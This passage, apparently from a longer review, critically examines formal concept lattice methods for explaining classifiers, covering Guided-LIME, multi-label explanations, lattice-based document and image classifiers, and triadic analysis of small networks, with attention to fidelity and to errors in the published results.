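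Sangroya and colleagues do not report fidelity, the share of patients on whom the two classifiers agreed, but an upper limit can be estimated from their other figures. For every 100 diabetic patients in the test set, the network labelled about 82 people diabetic, 63 of them correctly. The lattice classifier labelled about 125, 90 of them correctly. The two therefore gave different results for at least 43 people per 100 diabetic patients. The network's accuracy figures imply that 54% of the test patients were diabetic, and the lattice classifier's imply 60%. With either percentage, fidelity was below 80%. This estimate assumes that both sets of figures cover the same patients, but they may not, because the two percentages differ.

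The repair looks easy. If the altered patients went to the network instead, a change in the result would be evidence about the network.

### Gaps in the published method

The text and the algorithm give the matching rule in opposite directions. According to the text, a patient matches a lattice if one of the lattice's intents contains all her attributes. In the algorithm, she matches if her attributes contain all of one of the lattice's intents. For example, a patient over 40 with high BMI and low blood pressure matches the intent "high BMI, low blood pressure" under the algorithm but not under the text.

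The rule in the text would hardly work for complete records. Every patient has exactly one range for each feature, so an intent can contain all the ranges of a new patient only if some training patient had the same range for every feature, and the classifier would be looking up identical patients. The rule in the algorithm matches the usual way of applying hypotheses and probably produced the published results.

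Other parts of the algorithm also differ from the description:

- A match with the lattice for class 0 sets the prediction to 1, and the reverse. This is presumably a misprint, since swapped labels would have turned an accuracy of 73% into about 27%.
- When a patient matches both lattices, the later match overwrites the earlier one, and the contradiction disappears.
- The algorithm never restores a feature after altering it. By the time it reaches the eighth feature, the other seven have changed too, but only the eighth gets the credit or blame.
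- There is no definition of how to alter a feature, so a reader doesn't know whether a high BMI should become normal or low.

The rule for recording responsibility is also strange. Taken together, its four branches credit a feature with class 1, diabetes, whenever the lattice result for the altered patient equals the network's result for the original one. If both classifiers classify a patient as healthy and changing her age makes no difference, the algorithm lists her age as possibly responsible for a diabetes classification. If the program worked this way, the columns of the feature table don't mean what their headings suggest.

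The paper also lists seven implications from the training data, each with a number of instances. One of them, that blood pressure in range 1, age in range 1 and BMI in range 2 imply diabetes, appears twice with its conditions in a different order, first with 41 instances and then with 178. Even if the smaller count is used, five implications that cannot apply to the same patient add up to 576 instances, more than the 540 training patients. None of the seven covers Aarav, whose predicted class is "no diabetes". The closest one differs from his description only in the age range, and it implies diabetes.

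Slips like these are common in short workshop papers, and the program may have worked correctly. But someone who wants to apply the framework to credit or botany has only the published description to work from.

### One dataset and one ontology

Sangroya and colleagues infer from the diabetes data alone that the framework will work in other domains, and they name computer vision as a future application. The inference is reasonable for the lattice, since the definitions of FCA apply to any table, but weaker for the ranges. The printed part of the ontology gives ranges for two of the eight features, and the researchers do not indicate how they divided the other six.

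The paper proposing the framework gives US-GAAP, the American accounting standards, as an example of an ontology for finance. These standards define how to measure a debt but not how much debt is too much for a borrower, so a credit version of the framework would need to get its cutoffs from somewhere else.

Sangroya and colleagues call LIME, the lattice framework's main competitor, "model and domain agnostic", so domain-independence doesn't distinguish the two. They claim that their framework's advantage over LIME is its sound theoretical basis.

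Anyone who builds a lattice from the same table gets the same concepts and implications, whereas LIME's random sampling can produce a different explanation on each run. The implications are rules stated in terms a physician can check. The framework also needs no access to the network's internals, so it could run on a classifier whose owner keeps the code secret, provided the owner releases the training data. However, the implications are guaranteed to hold only for the table of patients, and the network may not have learned them.

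The results suggest that a clinic could use the lattice classifier instead of the network, so that the explanations would describe the classifier that made the decision. This is Rudin's argument for readable models, applied to Sangroya and colleagues' figures. The lattice classifier was about as accurate as the network and found far more of the diabetic patients, though its precision was somewhat lower. A lead of three points on 150 patients is only four or five patients, so a clinic would want a larger test first.

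### Guided-LIME

In *Guided-LIME* (2020), Sangroya, Rastogi and colleagues give the lattice a smaller role. They use it to choose which cases to explain, and LIME explains them. SP-LIME gives a global view by selecting a varied set of local explanations, so it needs a pool of cases to select from. Explaining every case in a large dataset takes too long. Random sampling is faster but ignores correlations between features, so it can produce unlikely cases.

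Guided-LIME fills the pool in four steps:

1. It converts every feature to 0 or 1, in what the researchers call an ad hoc way.
2. It builds a lattice from the training data and derives rules from it. These rules may have exceptions. Guided-LIME ranks them by how often they hold and keeps the best *k*, a number that the researchers set separately for each domain.
3. It checks which training cases follow each rule, then selects cases that cover many rules without repeating one another.
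4. It passes these cases to SP-LIME.

LIME still sends its altered copies to the black box, so the weights describe the classifier being explained. The method needs no ontology, and Sangroya and colleagues tested it on three datasets from different fields, which is better evidence of domain-independence than the diabetes test. But the people who receive the explanation see only LIME's usual list of weighted features, without any concepts or rules from the lattice.

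The datasets were Iris (150 flowers of three species), Heart Disease (303 patients) and Adult (tens of thousands of people, classified by earnings). The black box was always a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In the first experiment, the researchers added 25% more features with random values and counted how often one of these noise features ranked first or second in an explanation, averaged over 100 runs. On all three datasets, Guided-LIME ranked noise features first or second less often than SP-LIME with random sampling did.

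This is a good result if the forests ignored the noise. But the forests trained on the noise features too, and may have learned accidental patterns in their random values, in which case an explanation ought to include those features. The experiment would have been more convincing if the researchers had measured how much each forest relied on the noise features.

The second experiment compared calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases where it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. To measure this, an analyst sorts *n* predictions into groups by confidence. If group *m* contains *n<sub>m</sub>* predictions, the expected and maximum calibration errors are

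$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|,\qquad \text{MCE}=\max_m\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the group and conf is the average confidence. Sangroya and colleagues assume that the explanation model with the calibration error closer to the black box's is the better approximation. These are the expected calibration errors:

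| Dataset | Noise features | Black box | Guided-LIME | Random SP-LIME | LIME on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.041 | – |
| Heart Disease | Yes | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.216 | – |
| Iris | Yes | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.033 | – |
| Adult | No | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Heart Disease | No | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Iris | No | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

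The maximum calibration errors are larger:

| Dataset | Noise features | Black box | Guided-LIME | Random SP-LIME | LIME on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | 0.187 | 0.372 | 0.428 | – |
| Heart Disease | Yes | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.326 | – |
| Iris | Yes | 0.307 | 0.311 | 0.178 | – |
| Adult | No | 0.190 | 0.353 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| Heart Disease | No | 0.681 | 0.546 | 0.475 | 0.297 |
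| Iris | No | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.408 |

Guided-LIME is closer to the black box than random SP-LIME in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is the maximum error on Adult without noise features, where SP-LIME is off by 0.029 and Guided-LIME by 0.163. Some of the differences are small, such as the gaps in expected error of 0.040 and 0.044 on Heart Disease without noise, and there is no measure of how much the figures vary between runs. Running LIME on all the cases gave a lower expected error than Guided-LIME on all three datasets, so Guided-LIME's advantage is that it takes less computation.

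Even a perfect match in calibration would not establish fidelity. Suppose a black box classifies 100 patients as diabetic or healthy, is 80% confident about each, and gets 80 right. A surrogate is also 80% confident about each and gets 80 right, but its 20 mistakes are on different patients. Both have a calibration error of zero, but they disagree on 40 patients, so the surrogate's fidelity is 60%.

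Calibration compares each model with the true labels, so it tests fidelity, the agreement between the two models, only indirectly. Either KL divergence or cross-entropy, both of which Sangroya and colleagues mention, would have tested fidelity more directly by comparing the two models' probabilities case by case.

### Sending the lattice's cases to the black box

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah use a lattice to explain the black box directly. Their method works on features with a fixed set of values. It treats every value as an attribute, so "no beak" can be a reason as well as "beak". The steps are as follows:

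1. Build a lattice from the data and derive its implications, with the number of cases that support each one.
2. Choose a cutoff, and generate every combination of feature values that respects the implications with at least that much support.
3. Build a second lattice from these artificial cases.
4. Run the black box on each case, and give every concept in the lattice the set of classes that occur among its cases.
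5. Read off the reasons. If only one class occurs at a concept, its attributes lead to that class. If a class is missing, the attributes rule it out.

The paper illustrates this with seven animals. For the bat, having no beak rules out "bird", not breathing in water rules out "fish", and bearing live young leads to "mammal". For the eagle, wings lead to "bird" with a confidence of only 2/3, because one of the three winged animals is the bat. The method also lists nearby cases with a different class. For example, a bat that had a beak and didn't bear live young would be classified as a bird.

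The cutoff determines how much of the black box's behaviour the explanation covers. With a cutoff of 1 or 2, the method generates only the seven original animals. With a cutoff of 6, the only implication left is that every animal has a skeleton, and the method generates all 256 combinations of the other eight attributes, including many impossible animals. LIME users face a similar choice when they set the width of the neighbourhood.

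At the widest setting, the explanations can be very strong. In one test, the black box was a formula with four whole-number features from −5 to 5:

$$-F_0+2F_1^2-3F_2^3+4F_3^4>0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{class 1}$$

The method ran the formula on all 14,641 possible inputs. One of its rules was that *F*<sub>2</sub> = −2 leads to class 1, which is correct because *F*<sub>2</sub> then contributes 24 and the other features can lower the total by at most 5. Since the method covered every possible input, the rule is a sufficient reason for class 1 and not only a pattern in the data.

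Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah also checked that the explanation of one case stayed the same when they divided the formula by 10, which doesn't affect the class, and that it changed when they reversed all the signs. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of Lattice Based XAI*, they claim to prove mathematically that the method passes such tests. Passing them is necessary, but any deterministic method that depends only on the inputs and the black box's outputs will pass the first.

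The main comparison used the public animal data from which Kwuida and Ignatov derived their rule for birds. The black box, which had 90.9% accuracy, was a decision tree, so the researchers could compare each explanation with the path the tree had followed. They did this for seven animals, one from each class, and describe the explanations as matching the path exactly.

The tree identifies mammals by a single feature, milk. The lattice explanation for one mammal also gives milk as a reason, but first it uses five other features to rule out the other classes, such as a backbone to rule out invertebrates. The tree doesn't check any of those five for this animal. The added reasons are correct for the animals in the table, but a reader could easily mistake them for the tree's reasons.

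The explanation for an amphibian has a more serious fault. It includes the rule that a venomous animal with four legs is an amphibian, with a confidence of 1. But the tree classifies every animal that gives milk as a mammal. A male platypus is venomous, has four legs and belongs to a species that gives milk, so the tree would classify it as a mammal if given those values. The rule could appear because the cutoff was 1, so the method ran the tree only on animals already in the data. A higher cutoff might have included a venomous, four-legged animal that gives milk and removed the rule.

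Later in 2022 the two researchers compared their method with LIME in *Comparative Study of XAI Using Formal Concept Lattice and LIME*. They object that LIME's weights come from a surrogate, that it treats features as independent, and that the cases it generates at random may be meaningless. The lattice method generates cases that respect the patterns in the data and can give combinations of values as reasons. For one fish in the animal data, fins alone led to "fish" with a confidence of 0.625, while fins and eggs together raised the confidence to 1. LIME would give each feature a separate weight and would not show that the combination matters. The abstract describes the lattice's advantages but gives no fidelity score for either method, so the comparison doesn't establish which one describes a classifier more accurately.

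## How have lattice methods fared on text, images and neural networks?

The lattice explainers described so far ran mostly on tables whose column headings a reader could understand. For text and images, someone has to choose the rows and columns of the formal context, because a document contains hundreds of different words and a single pixel means nothing on its own.

Some researchers use lattices to explain an existing classifier, and those explanations need to be tested for fidelity to it. Others build a new classifier from a lattice. The lattice's rules make that classifier's decisions, so they should be judged on their readability and accuracy.

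### Pairing features with predicted labels

Radja, Djouadi and Tabia (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis*, explain existing classifiers that can give one case several labels, such as a programming question tagged both "Python" and "MySQL". The method works as follows:

1. It finds the cases most similar to the one in question, between 10 and 100 of them, and runs the classifier on each.
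2. It pairs every feature a case has with every label the classifier gives it. A question that contains "table" and "login" and gets the labels MySQL and PHP has four pairs.
3. It builds a yes/no table with a row for each case and a column for each pair, and computes the formal concepts.
4. It drops any concept that covers fewer cases than another with the same labels and only adds features to it.
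5. For each label, it reads the "decisive attribute sets" off the remaining concepts.

Features and labels have to be paired because the data have three dimensions (cases, features and labels), while an ordinary formal context has two. A three-dimensional version of the theory exists, but it takes much more computation. The pairs are easy to split afterwards. Each case has every combination of its features and labels, so the pairs common to a group of cases are all the combinations of the features and labels those cases share.

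Radja and colleagues illustrate the method with six cases, three features and three labels.

| Case | Features | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | a1, a2 | c1, c3 |
| x2 | a1 | c1 |
| x3 | a1, a3 | c1 |
| x4 | a3 | c2 |
| x5 | a1, a2, a3 | c1, c3 |
| x6 | a1, a2 | c1, c3 |

One concept, for example, consists of the cases x1, x5 and x6, the labels c1 and c3, and the features a1 and a2. If only one remaining concept has a given label, its features are the decisive set for that label. If several do, the method takes each case that belongs to some but not all of these concepts, and merges the features of every concept the case belongs to.

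### Are the decisive sets sufficient?

Radja and colleagues define a decisive attribute set as the smallest set of features that leads the classifier to predict a label, whatever the other features are. Calling such a set a sufficient reason for the prediction is a strong claim, which a reader can check against the six cases.

| Label | Decisive set | Cases that have the set | Those with the label |
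|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | a1 | x1, x2, x3, x5, x6 | All five |
| c2 | a3 | x3, x4, x5 | x4 only |
| c3 | a1, a2 | x1, x5, x6 | All three |

The claim fails for c2 because x3 and x5 have a3, but the classifier labels neither of them c2. The set for c3 is sufficient within the table but not the smallest, since a2 alone picks out the same three cases.

The fault comes from how the method uses the paired table. The column for "c2 with a3" has a cross for x4 and a blank for every other object. x2 has a blank because it lacks the feature, but x3 has one because it has the feature without the label, which makes it a counterexample. The table doesn't distinguish these two cases. When the method searches for reasons for c2, it considers only concepts that include c2, so x3 and x5 never count against a3.

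The JSM method would have prevented this, because it rejects any hypothesis that a case outside the class satisfies. With that check, c2 would have no reason, because x4's only feature is a3. The absence of a1 sets x4 apart, but the method records only features that are present. Radja and colleagues leave absent features to future work.

Their medical example has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists 14 patients, which of nine symptoms each one has, and a classifier's predictions of asthma, bronchiolitis, COPD (a chronic lung disease) and COVID. Four of the patients have identical symptoms but four different sets of predicted diseases. The classifier predicts asthma and COVID for one of them and only COVID for another, so no set of symptoms can guarantee the first patient's asthma prediction. No classifier that uses only these symptoms and always gives the same output for the same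 input could have produced the table.

For COVID, the method gives two decisive sets. The smaller one is fever, headache and "curvature", probably a mistranslation of the French *courbatures* (body aches). The larger one adds a dry cough and shortness of breath. Neither set is minimal, because headache alone is enough to identify exactly the seven patients labelled COVID.

Radja and colleagues also give each feature *a* an importance score for each label *c*:

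$$\text{importance}(a,c)=\frac{\text{number of cases in concepts that include both } a \text{ and } c}{\text{number of cases in concepts that include } c}$$

Four patients have the COPD label. A loose cough appears in concepts that cover all four, so its importance is 1, while wheezing covers two of them and gets 0.5. Like recall, the score measures the share of patients with the label that a feature covers and ignores how often the feature occurs without the label. Fever has an importance of 6/7 for asthma, although five of the 11 patients with a fever don't have the asthma label. A feature that every patient had would score 1 for every disease.

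### Questions, reviews and aviation reports

The experiments used three collections of text.

| Collection | Documents | Words used as features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 499 | 100 | 5 programming technologies |
| Yelp reviews | 10,806 | 671 | 5, such as good food or good service |
| Aviation safety reports | 28,596 | 500 | 22 kinds of problem |

The words came from standard text processing, which removes very common words and keeps a selection of the rest. Nobody with aviation knowledge chose or grouped them. On each collection, Radja and colleagues explained three types of classifier. Label Powerset treats every combination of labels as a separate class, RAkEL combines ten such models, each handling three labels, and ML-KNN predicts from the labels of the ten most similar training documents.

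They follow one Stack Overflow question in detail. As the neighbourhood grows, so does the list of reasons for the MySQL label, here for Label Powerset:

| Similar questions used | Decisive sets for MySQL | Different words in those sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 11 |
| 50 | 17 | 19 |
| 100 | 45 | 32 |

The question and the classifier are the same in every row. Only the number of other questions in the table changes, and each of those may add another set. A list of 45 alternatives is hardly a compact explanation, and someone who wants the reasons for this one question still has to find the sets whose words appear in it.

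The classifier gave the MySQL label to 36 of the 50 neighbours. The most common set, the single word "sqlalchemy" (a Python library for databases), accounts for nine questions. Nine of the 17 sets account for one question each, including "login", "change" and "position, can". Since 72% of the neighbours have the label, almost any word in them is likely to appear in at least one neighbour with that label. Six of the 17 sets contain another set from the list. For example, "database, python" contains "database".

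Radja and colleagues turn the sets into rules and report each rule's coverage. The rule that "sqlalchemy" leads to MySQL has a coverage of 0.18, because nine of the 50 neighbours have both the word and the label. Coverage doesn't show how many neighbours have the word without the label, which a reader needs to know before relying on the rule. Precision, which Liartis and colleagues report for their semantic queries, would fill this gap and is easy to compute. For a3 and c2 in the six-case example, it is 1/3.

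The other collections show the same growth. For the "good food" label on Yelp and the ML-KNN classifier, 100 neighbours yield an average of 87.09 decisive sets, which use 42% of the 671 words. Radja and colleagues say their averages cover ten cases, but ten whole numbers can't average 87.09. The decimals are consistent with 11 Yelp reviews and seven aviation reports.

Running time varies even more. An explanation took less than a quarter of a second on Stack Overflow, up to 30 seconds on Yelp, and 20 minutes for RAkEL on the aviation reports with 100 neighbours. Pairing 500 words with 22 labels gives the aviation reports 11,000 columns, compared with 500 for Stack Overflow. Radja and colleagues point out that LIME has to query the classifier on hundreds or thousands of altered copies, while their method needs only its predictions for the neighbours. That saves queries and avoids meaningless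 artificial cases. But without altering cases, the method can't show whether a prediction would stay the same if the other features changed, which is what "decisive" is supposed to mean.

In their abstract, Radja and colleagues claim "high local fidelity", but they report no fidelity figure. They discuss how the method compares with LIME, SHAP and Anchors, a rule-based method from LIME's inventors, but report no experimental comparison. Their examples also don't match their experiments. One is a rule for recognising duplicate questions on Stack Overflow, but the classifiers for that data predicted tags. Another gives "fast service" and "friendly atmosphere" as reasons for a Yelp label, but the features in that data are single words.

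The experiments are better evidence of domain-independence than of fidelity. The same procedure ran on programming questions, restaurant reviews and aviation reports, whereas Sangroya and colleagues tested their lattice framework only on diabetes data. But all three collections represented each document by which words it contained, so the experiments didn't require choosing thresholds for measurements such as blood pressure or dividing photographs into regions.

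### Classifiers built from lattices

The document classifier in Parakal and Kuznetsov's *Intrinsically Interpretable Document Classification via Concept Lattices* does take counterexamples into account. They used 1,000 newsgroup documents in ten classes, such as food, politics and sport, and kept 100 of them for testing. The objects are documents, and the attributes are 96 keywords that a program extracted from the training documents. Each class has its own lattice, ranging in size from 185 concepts for food to 986 for technology.

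Their simpler classifier compares a new document with the concepts of each class. It ignores any concept with more than 20 counterexamples, which are training documents from other classes that have all the concept's keywords. It gives a concept points if the concept shares enough keywords with the document, and more points if the concept covers many training documents. It then picks the class with the highest average. This classifier got 64 of the 100 test documents right.

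The second version adds a neural network. Parakal and Kuznetsov train the network on pairs of concepts to predict whether one lies above the other in a lattice. They then give it pairs made up of a new document and a concept, and count the links it predicts. The score for a class with lattice *L* is

$$\text{score}(L)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j\in L}\frac{\text{link}(j)}{1+\text{counterexamples}(j)}$$

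where link(*j*) is 1 if the network connects the document to concept *j* and 0 otherwise. A concept with no counterexamples counts in full, and one with four counts for a fifth. This version got 74 documents right. With only ten test documents per class, the gain is uncertain.

Parakal and Kuznetsov call the second version intrinsically interpretable, which is only partly true. A reader can see which concepts contributed to a decision and look up their keywords, but a six-layer network selects the concepts to link to the document. Nothing in the design prevents it from selecting a concept whose keywords the document lacks. The simpler version has no network, so a patient reader could recompute its scores by hand.

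Parakal and Kuznetsov also list the concept that contributed most to each class. For food it is "cup, inch, vegetable" and for politics "bbc, government, local", both of which make sense. For medicine it is "medical, wvnvms". "Wvnvms" looks like the name of a computer, presumably from the message headers, and is similar to the header words that LIME revealed in a newsgroup classifier. They describe the keywords as intuitively logical and don't comment on "wvnvms". A medical vocabulary would not have included it, so choosing the attributes automatically exposed a likely fault.

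Images are harder because they contain no ready-made words. Khatri, Voshall and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Image Classification Model Using Formal Concept Analysis Based Classifier*, set out to develop a "domain independent image classifier". Their objects are images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The attributes come from the images in several stages:

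1. A neural network learns to compress the 784 pixels of each image into 16 or 32 numbers from which it can redraw the image.
2. The researchers retrain the compressing half of the network to tell the ten digits apart.
3. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sums that best separate the classes, reduces the numbers to four or nine.
4. A single threshold turns each of these into a yes/no attribute.

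The method then builds a lattice from the training images and labels each concept with the most common digit among its images. A new image gets the digit of the concept whose attributes differ least from its own.

The best version with four attributes classified 64% of the test images correctly, and the best with nine classified 97.4%. Published figures are 96.2% for a random forest and 99.8% for an image network. Khatri and colleagues tried 1,000 thresholds for each version and report the best results. They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose the threshold, so their figures may be slightly too high.

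The steps this lattice takes to classify an image are easy to follow, but its attributes have no meaning that a person could name. The four-attribute version classifies an image with attribute *b* as a 3, one with *d* as a 6, and one with both as a 5. Khatri and colleagues suggest that this reflects the shapes of the digits, since a 5 resembles the lower half of a 3 and the upper half of a 6. But *b* is a weighted sum of network outputs that depend on the whole image, and the researchers didn't check whether it responds to the lower half of a 3. Without that check, "*b* is above the threshold" is what Kovalerchuk and colleagues call a quasi-explanation. The more accurate versions are also harder to read because they use more attributes, and four attributes allow at most 16 concepts while nine allow up to 512.

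Khatri and colleagues tested the classifier only on digits and planned to apply it to images of colon cancer. They expect it to work on any image collection, though they would change the feature extraction where that improves the results. The lattice step would still apply, but a pathologist would see a new set of unnamed attributes. The classifier can't explain the decisions of the neural network it was derived from, because the lattice replaces the part of the network that made them.

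Lattice classifiers for ordinary tables avoid this problem because their attributes come from named columns. Souissi and colleagues rank the columns by how much information they give about the class, correcting for columns with many different values, and build rules only from a top percentage of them. Their example table records the weather on seven days and whether people played outside. The method selects the outlook column, and the resulting rules are to play when it is overcast or rainy and stay in when it is sunny.

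Both sunny days in the table were also hot and humid, so the formal concept contains all three attributes, but the printed rule includes only the sun. Dropping the other two gives a shorter rule that also covers a cool sunny day, for which the table has no evidence. Several rules can vote on a new case, each weighted by the share of training cases it covers. The rule for rainy days gets one of its three days wrong, yet it outweighs the rule for sunny days, which covers two and gets both right. If no rule applies, the classifier assigns no class. Souissi and colleagues therefore count unclassified cases separately from errors in their tests on 16 public datasets, including diabetes, credit and animal data.

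### Using a lattice to train a network

A lattice can also shape a neural network during training. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) extends the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues. An ordinary bottleneck model predicts all its named concepts in one layer, just before the final decision. Vemuri and colleagues spread the concepts through the network, with general concepts in early layers and specific ones in later layers.

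The objects in their lattice are image classes, such as cat, tiger and dog, and the attributes are properties such as "vertebrate" and "feline". Experts supplied the properties for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, and a language model supplied them for the other two collections, ImageNet100 and CIFAR100.

An image network processes a picture in a series of blocks, and the researchers match each level of the lattice to a block. For each block, they cluster the training images by the block's output, using as many clusters as there are classes, and calculate the average number of classes per cluster. They assign each level to the earliest block whose clusters contain, on average, no more classes than the level's concepts do.

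Each chosen block is trained to predict the properties at its level and the group of classes the image could still belong to. Whiskers and fur might narrow the group to cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and a later block might use "domesticated" to narrow it to cats and dogs. Classes that an early block rules out rarely return to the group in later blocks.

Vemuri and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, to write a hierarchy of properties and trained the same kind of network with it. They tested both versions by switching off a random 1% of the properties and measuring accuracy again. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

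| Network | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 88.3 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| Lattice properties, all placed after the last block | 88.4 | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Lattice levels spread through the network | 91.9 | 92.1 | 79.5 |
| The same, with 1% of properties off | 60.6 | 91.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4 hierarchy spread through the network | 91.5 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| The same, with 1% of properties off | 89.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 |

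Distributing the lattice levels across the network's layers outperformed the ordinary bottleneck on all three datasets. But the lattice and GPT-4's hierarchy were within a point of each other in accuracy on every dataset, so accuracy is no reason to prefer a lattice.

The case for the lattice rests on how much accuracy falls when properties are switched off. Vemuri and colleagues read a small loss as a sign of leakage, the extra information in concept scores that Mahinpei and colleagues described. On this reading, the lattice version's large losses count in its favour because they show that it relies on its properties. But a small loss could also mean that the remaining properties make up for the missing ones, and many users would call a network fragile if it lost 31 points when 1% of its properties were switched off. On AwA2, the only collection with properties from experts, both versions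 lost less than one point, so the lattice showed no advantage on either reading.

The division into levels does help correct mistakes. If a network mistakes a dog for an elephant, the error probably lies in a general property. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, the error probably lies in a specific one. The researchers find the block at which the correct class is eliminated and change properties there. On ImageNet100, this corrected more errors than changing properties at the last layer.

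The method uses the lattice during training, so it can't explain an already trained network. Like the bird labels of Koh and colleagues, its properties are assigned to classes rather than individual photographs, so a network may learn to predict a property that the photograph doesn't show.

### Taking a trained network apart

Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, uses the three-dimensional version of concept analysis that Radja and colleagues avoided. The method uses the weights of a finished network, so it is not model-agnostic. It also requires the network to take an unusual input, with one number for every possible combination of present and absent attributes. Each number is a product of the attribute values or their complements.

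In Schmitt's example, a case has the value 0.8 for attribute *a*<sub>1</sub> and 0.1 for *a*<sub>2</sub>, so the number for "only *a*<sub>1</sub>" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

| Combination | Input for this case | Network's weight | Weight as a whole number from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | −8 | 0 |
| Only *a*<sub>2</sub> | 0.02 | 3 | 3 |
| Only *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0.72 | 6 | 3 |
| Both | 0.08 | 2 | 2 |

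The weighted sum of the inputs is 3.1, which is above the threshold of 2, so the case belongs to the class. The whole numbers in the last column are the weights, rescaled and rounded down. They give a score of 2.38 against a rescaled threshold of 2.36, so the decision is the same but the margin is much smaller.

A real network needs several such lists of weights. Schmitt's networks have one layer of ReLU nodes, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so each node is either on or off for a given case. Cases with the same pattern of on and off nodes form a cell, within which the whole network reduces to one weighted sum. The table's three dimensions are the cells, the combinations of attributes, and the binary digits of the rounded weights. A triadic concept is a box of crosses in this table that can't grow in any direction.

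In the example, there is only one cell. The two combinations with weight 3 form one box, which means "exactly one of the two attributes", and the combination with weight 2 forms another, which means "both attributes". The network's behaviour in this cell comes down to

$$\text{score}=3\times[\text{exactly one of } a_1, a_2]+2\times[\text{both}]$$

where each bracket stands for the sum of the matching inputs.

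Such an explanation comes with a limit on its error, which the other lattice explainers lack. If the weights range from *w*<sub>min</sub> to *w*<sub>max</sub> and the analyst uses *k* binary digits, the error in any one weight is at most

$$\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^{k+1}}$$

The inputs for a case always add up to 1, so the error in the score can't be larger than this either. With seven digits, the error is at most 1/256 of the range. The explanation can differ from the network only on cases whose scores lie that close to the threshold.

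Schmitt applied the method to a network that predicts whether a person will donate blood, using data on 178 people who did and 178 who didn't. The four attributes are the months since the last donation, the number of donations, the total blood given, and the months since the first donation. The network has five ReLU nodes, and both it and the logical version are 74% accurate. Schmitt concentrates on five cells, which contain 305 of the 356 people.

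One of the resulting rules is simple: it describes people who gave blood recently and often, gave a large amount in total, and started not long ago. Everyone it selected was a donor, but it covered only 9% of the donors. Two of the other results are decision trees that Schmitt considers hard to interpret and splits into separate paths. One path combines many donations with little blood in total. If every donation takes about the same amount, hardly anyone can fit that description. The network cannot take this into account, and Schmitt recommends that an expert in the field and an expert in logic read the results together.

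The method can achieve this fidelity only for very small networks, because it needs one input for each combination of attributes. Four attributes need 16 inputs, ten need 1,024, and 20 need more than a million, so the method can't handle a photograph or even the 96 keywords of the document classifier. It also can't explain a network trained directly on the attributes, because that network lacks the combination inputs.

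## What must be rebuilt when a lattice method moves to a new task?

Lattice methods have run on medical records, animals, restaurant reviews and handwritten digits, so some part of them carries over from one task to another. A team that moves a lattice explainer from diabetes to credit might reuse its procedure, meaning the steps and their settings. It might reuse the attributes and the background knowledge behind them, such as the cutoff for a high BMI. Or it might reuse a lattice it has already computed. (*Transfer* has another meaning in *Transferable XAI*, which is about people relating one task's explanations to another.)

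### Procedure, attributes and lattice

The procedure for building a lattice is easy to move to a new task. Galasso (2025), in *Formal Concept Analysis*, notes that it has no parameters to set. In the research Galasso reviews on families of similar software, the same theory worked on user stories, functional requirements and blocks of code without adaptation. But an explainer usually adds its own settings. Radja and colleagues had to choose how many similar cases to include, and Guided-LIME used ad hoc thresholds and a different number of rules for each domain. A team that has to retune such settings for every task is reusing only part of the procedure.

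Whether the attributes carry over depends on how close the two tasks are. A model of heart disease in adults can probably reuse the BMI and blood pressure ranges from a diabetes model. A model for children can reuse the BMI column but not the cutoff, because physicians compare a child's BMI with that of other children of the same age and sex. A credit model can reuse little except age.

Columns with the same name can also mean different things. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "pepper", which can be a spice or a vegetable. A lattice built from two restaurants' tables would group dishes that have only the word in common. One clinic may measure glucose after a night's fast and another two hours after a sugary drink. A reading of 150 means something different in each,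 but both readings would be marked in the same "glucose above 140" column.

A computed lattice usually can't be reused for a new task, because its implications are guaranteed to hold only for the table it came from. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, gives a table of five students in which the exam mark determines the student's gender. Only two students have the same mark, and both are women. Ignatov calls the dependency a coincidence of the small dataset, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for another class of students.

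The team can reuse some of the old work if it adds new patients to the existing table and keeps the same columns. Every old intent is still an intent, because the patients who shared those attributes are still in the table. But new intents can appear, implications that held before can fail, and a new patient from the other class can disqualify a reason.

The lattice can also be reused when only the classifier changes. The six concepts of the four-patient table don't depend on the diagnoses. If a second classifier labelled P2 and P3 diabetic instead of P1 and P2, the lattice would stay the same, but the reason would become "high BMI, over 40".

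Old implications can also serve as questions for an expert. Gutierrez and colleagues mention conceptual exploration, in which a program shows an expert the dependencies in a table and asks for counterexamples. A diabetes team could take "high glucose implies high BMI" to a new clinic and ask whether anyone there has seen a patient with high glucose but without a high BMI.

### Turning a number into columns

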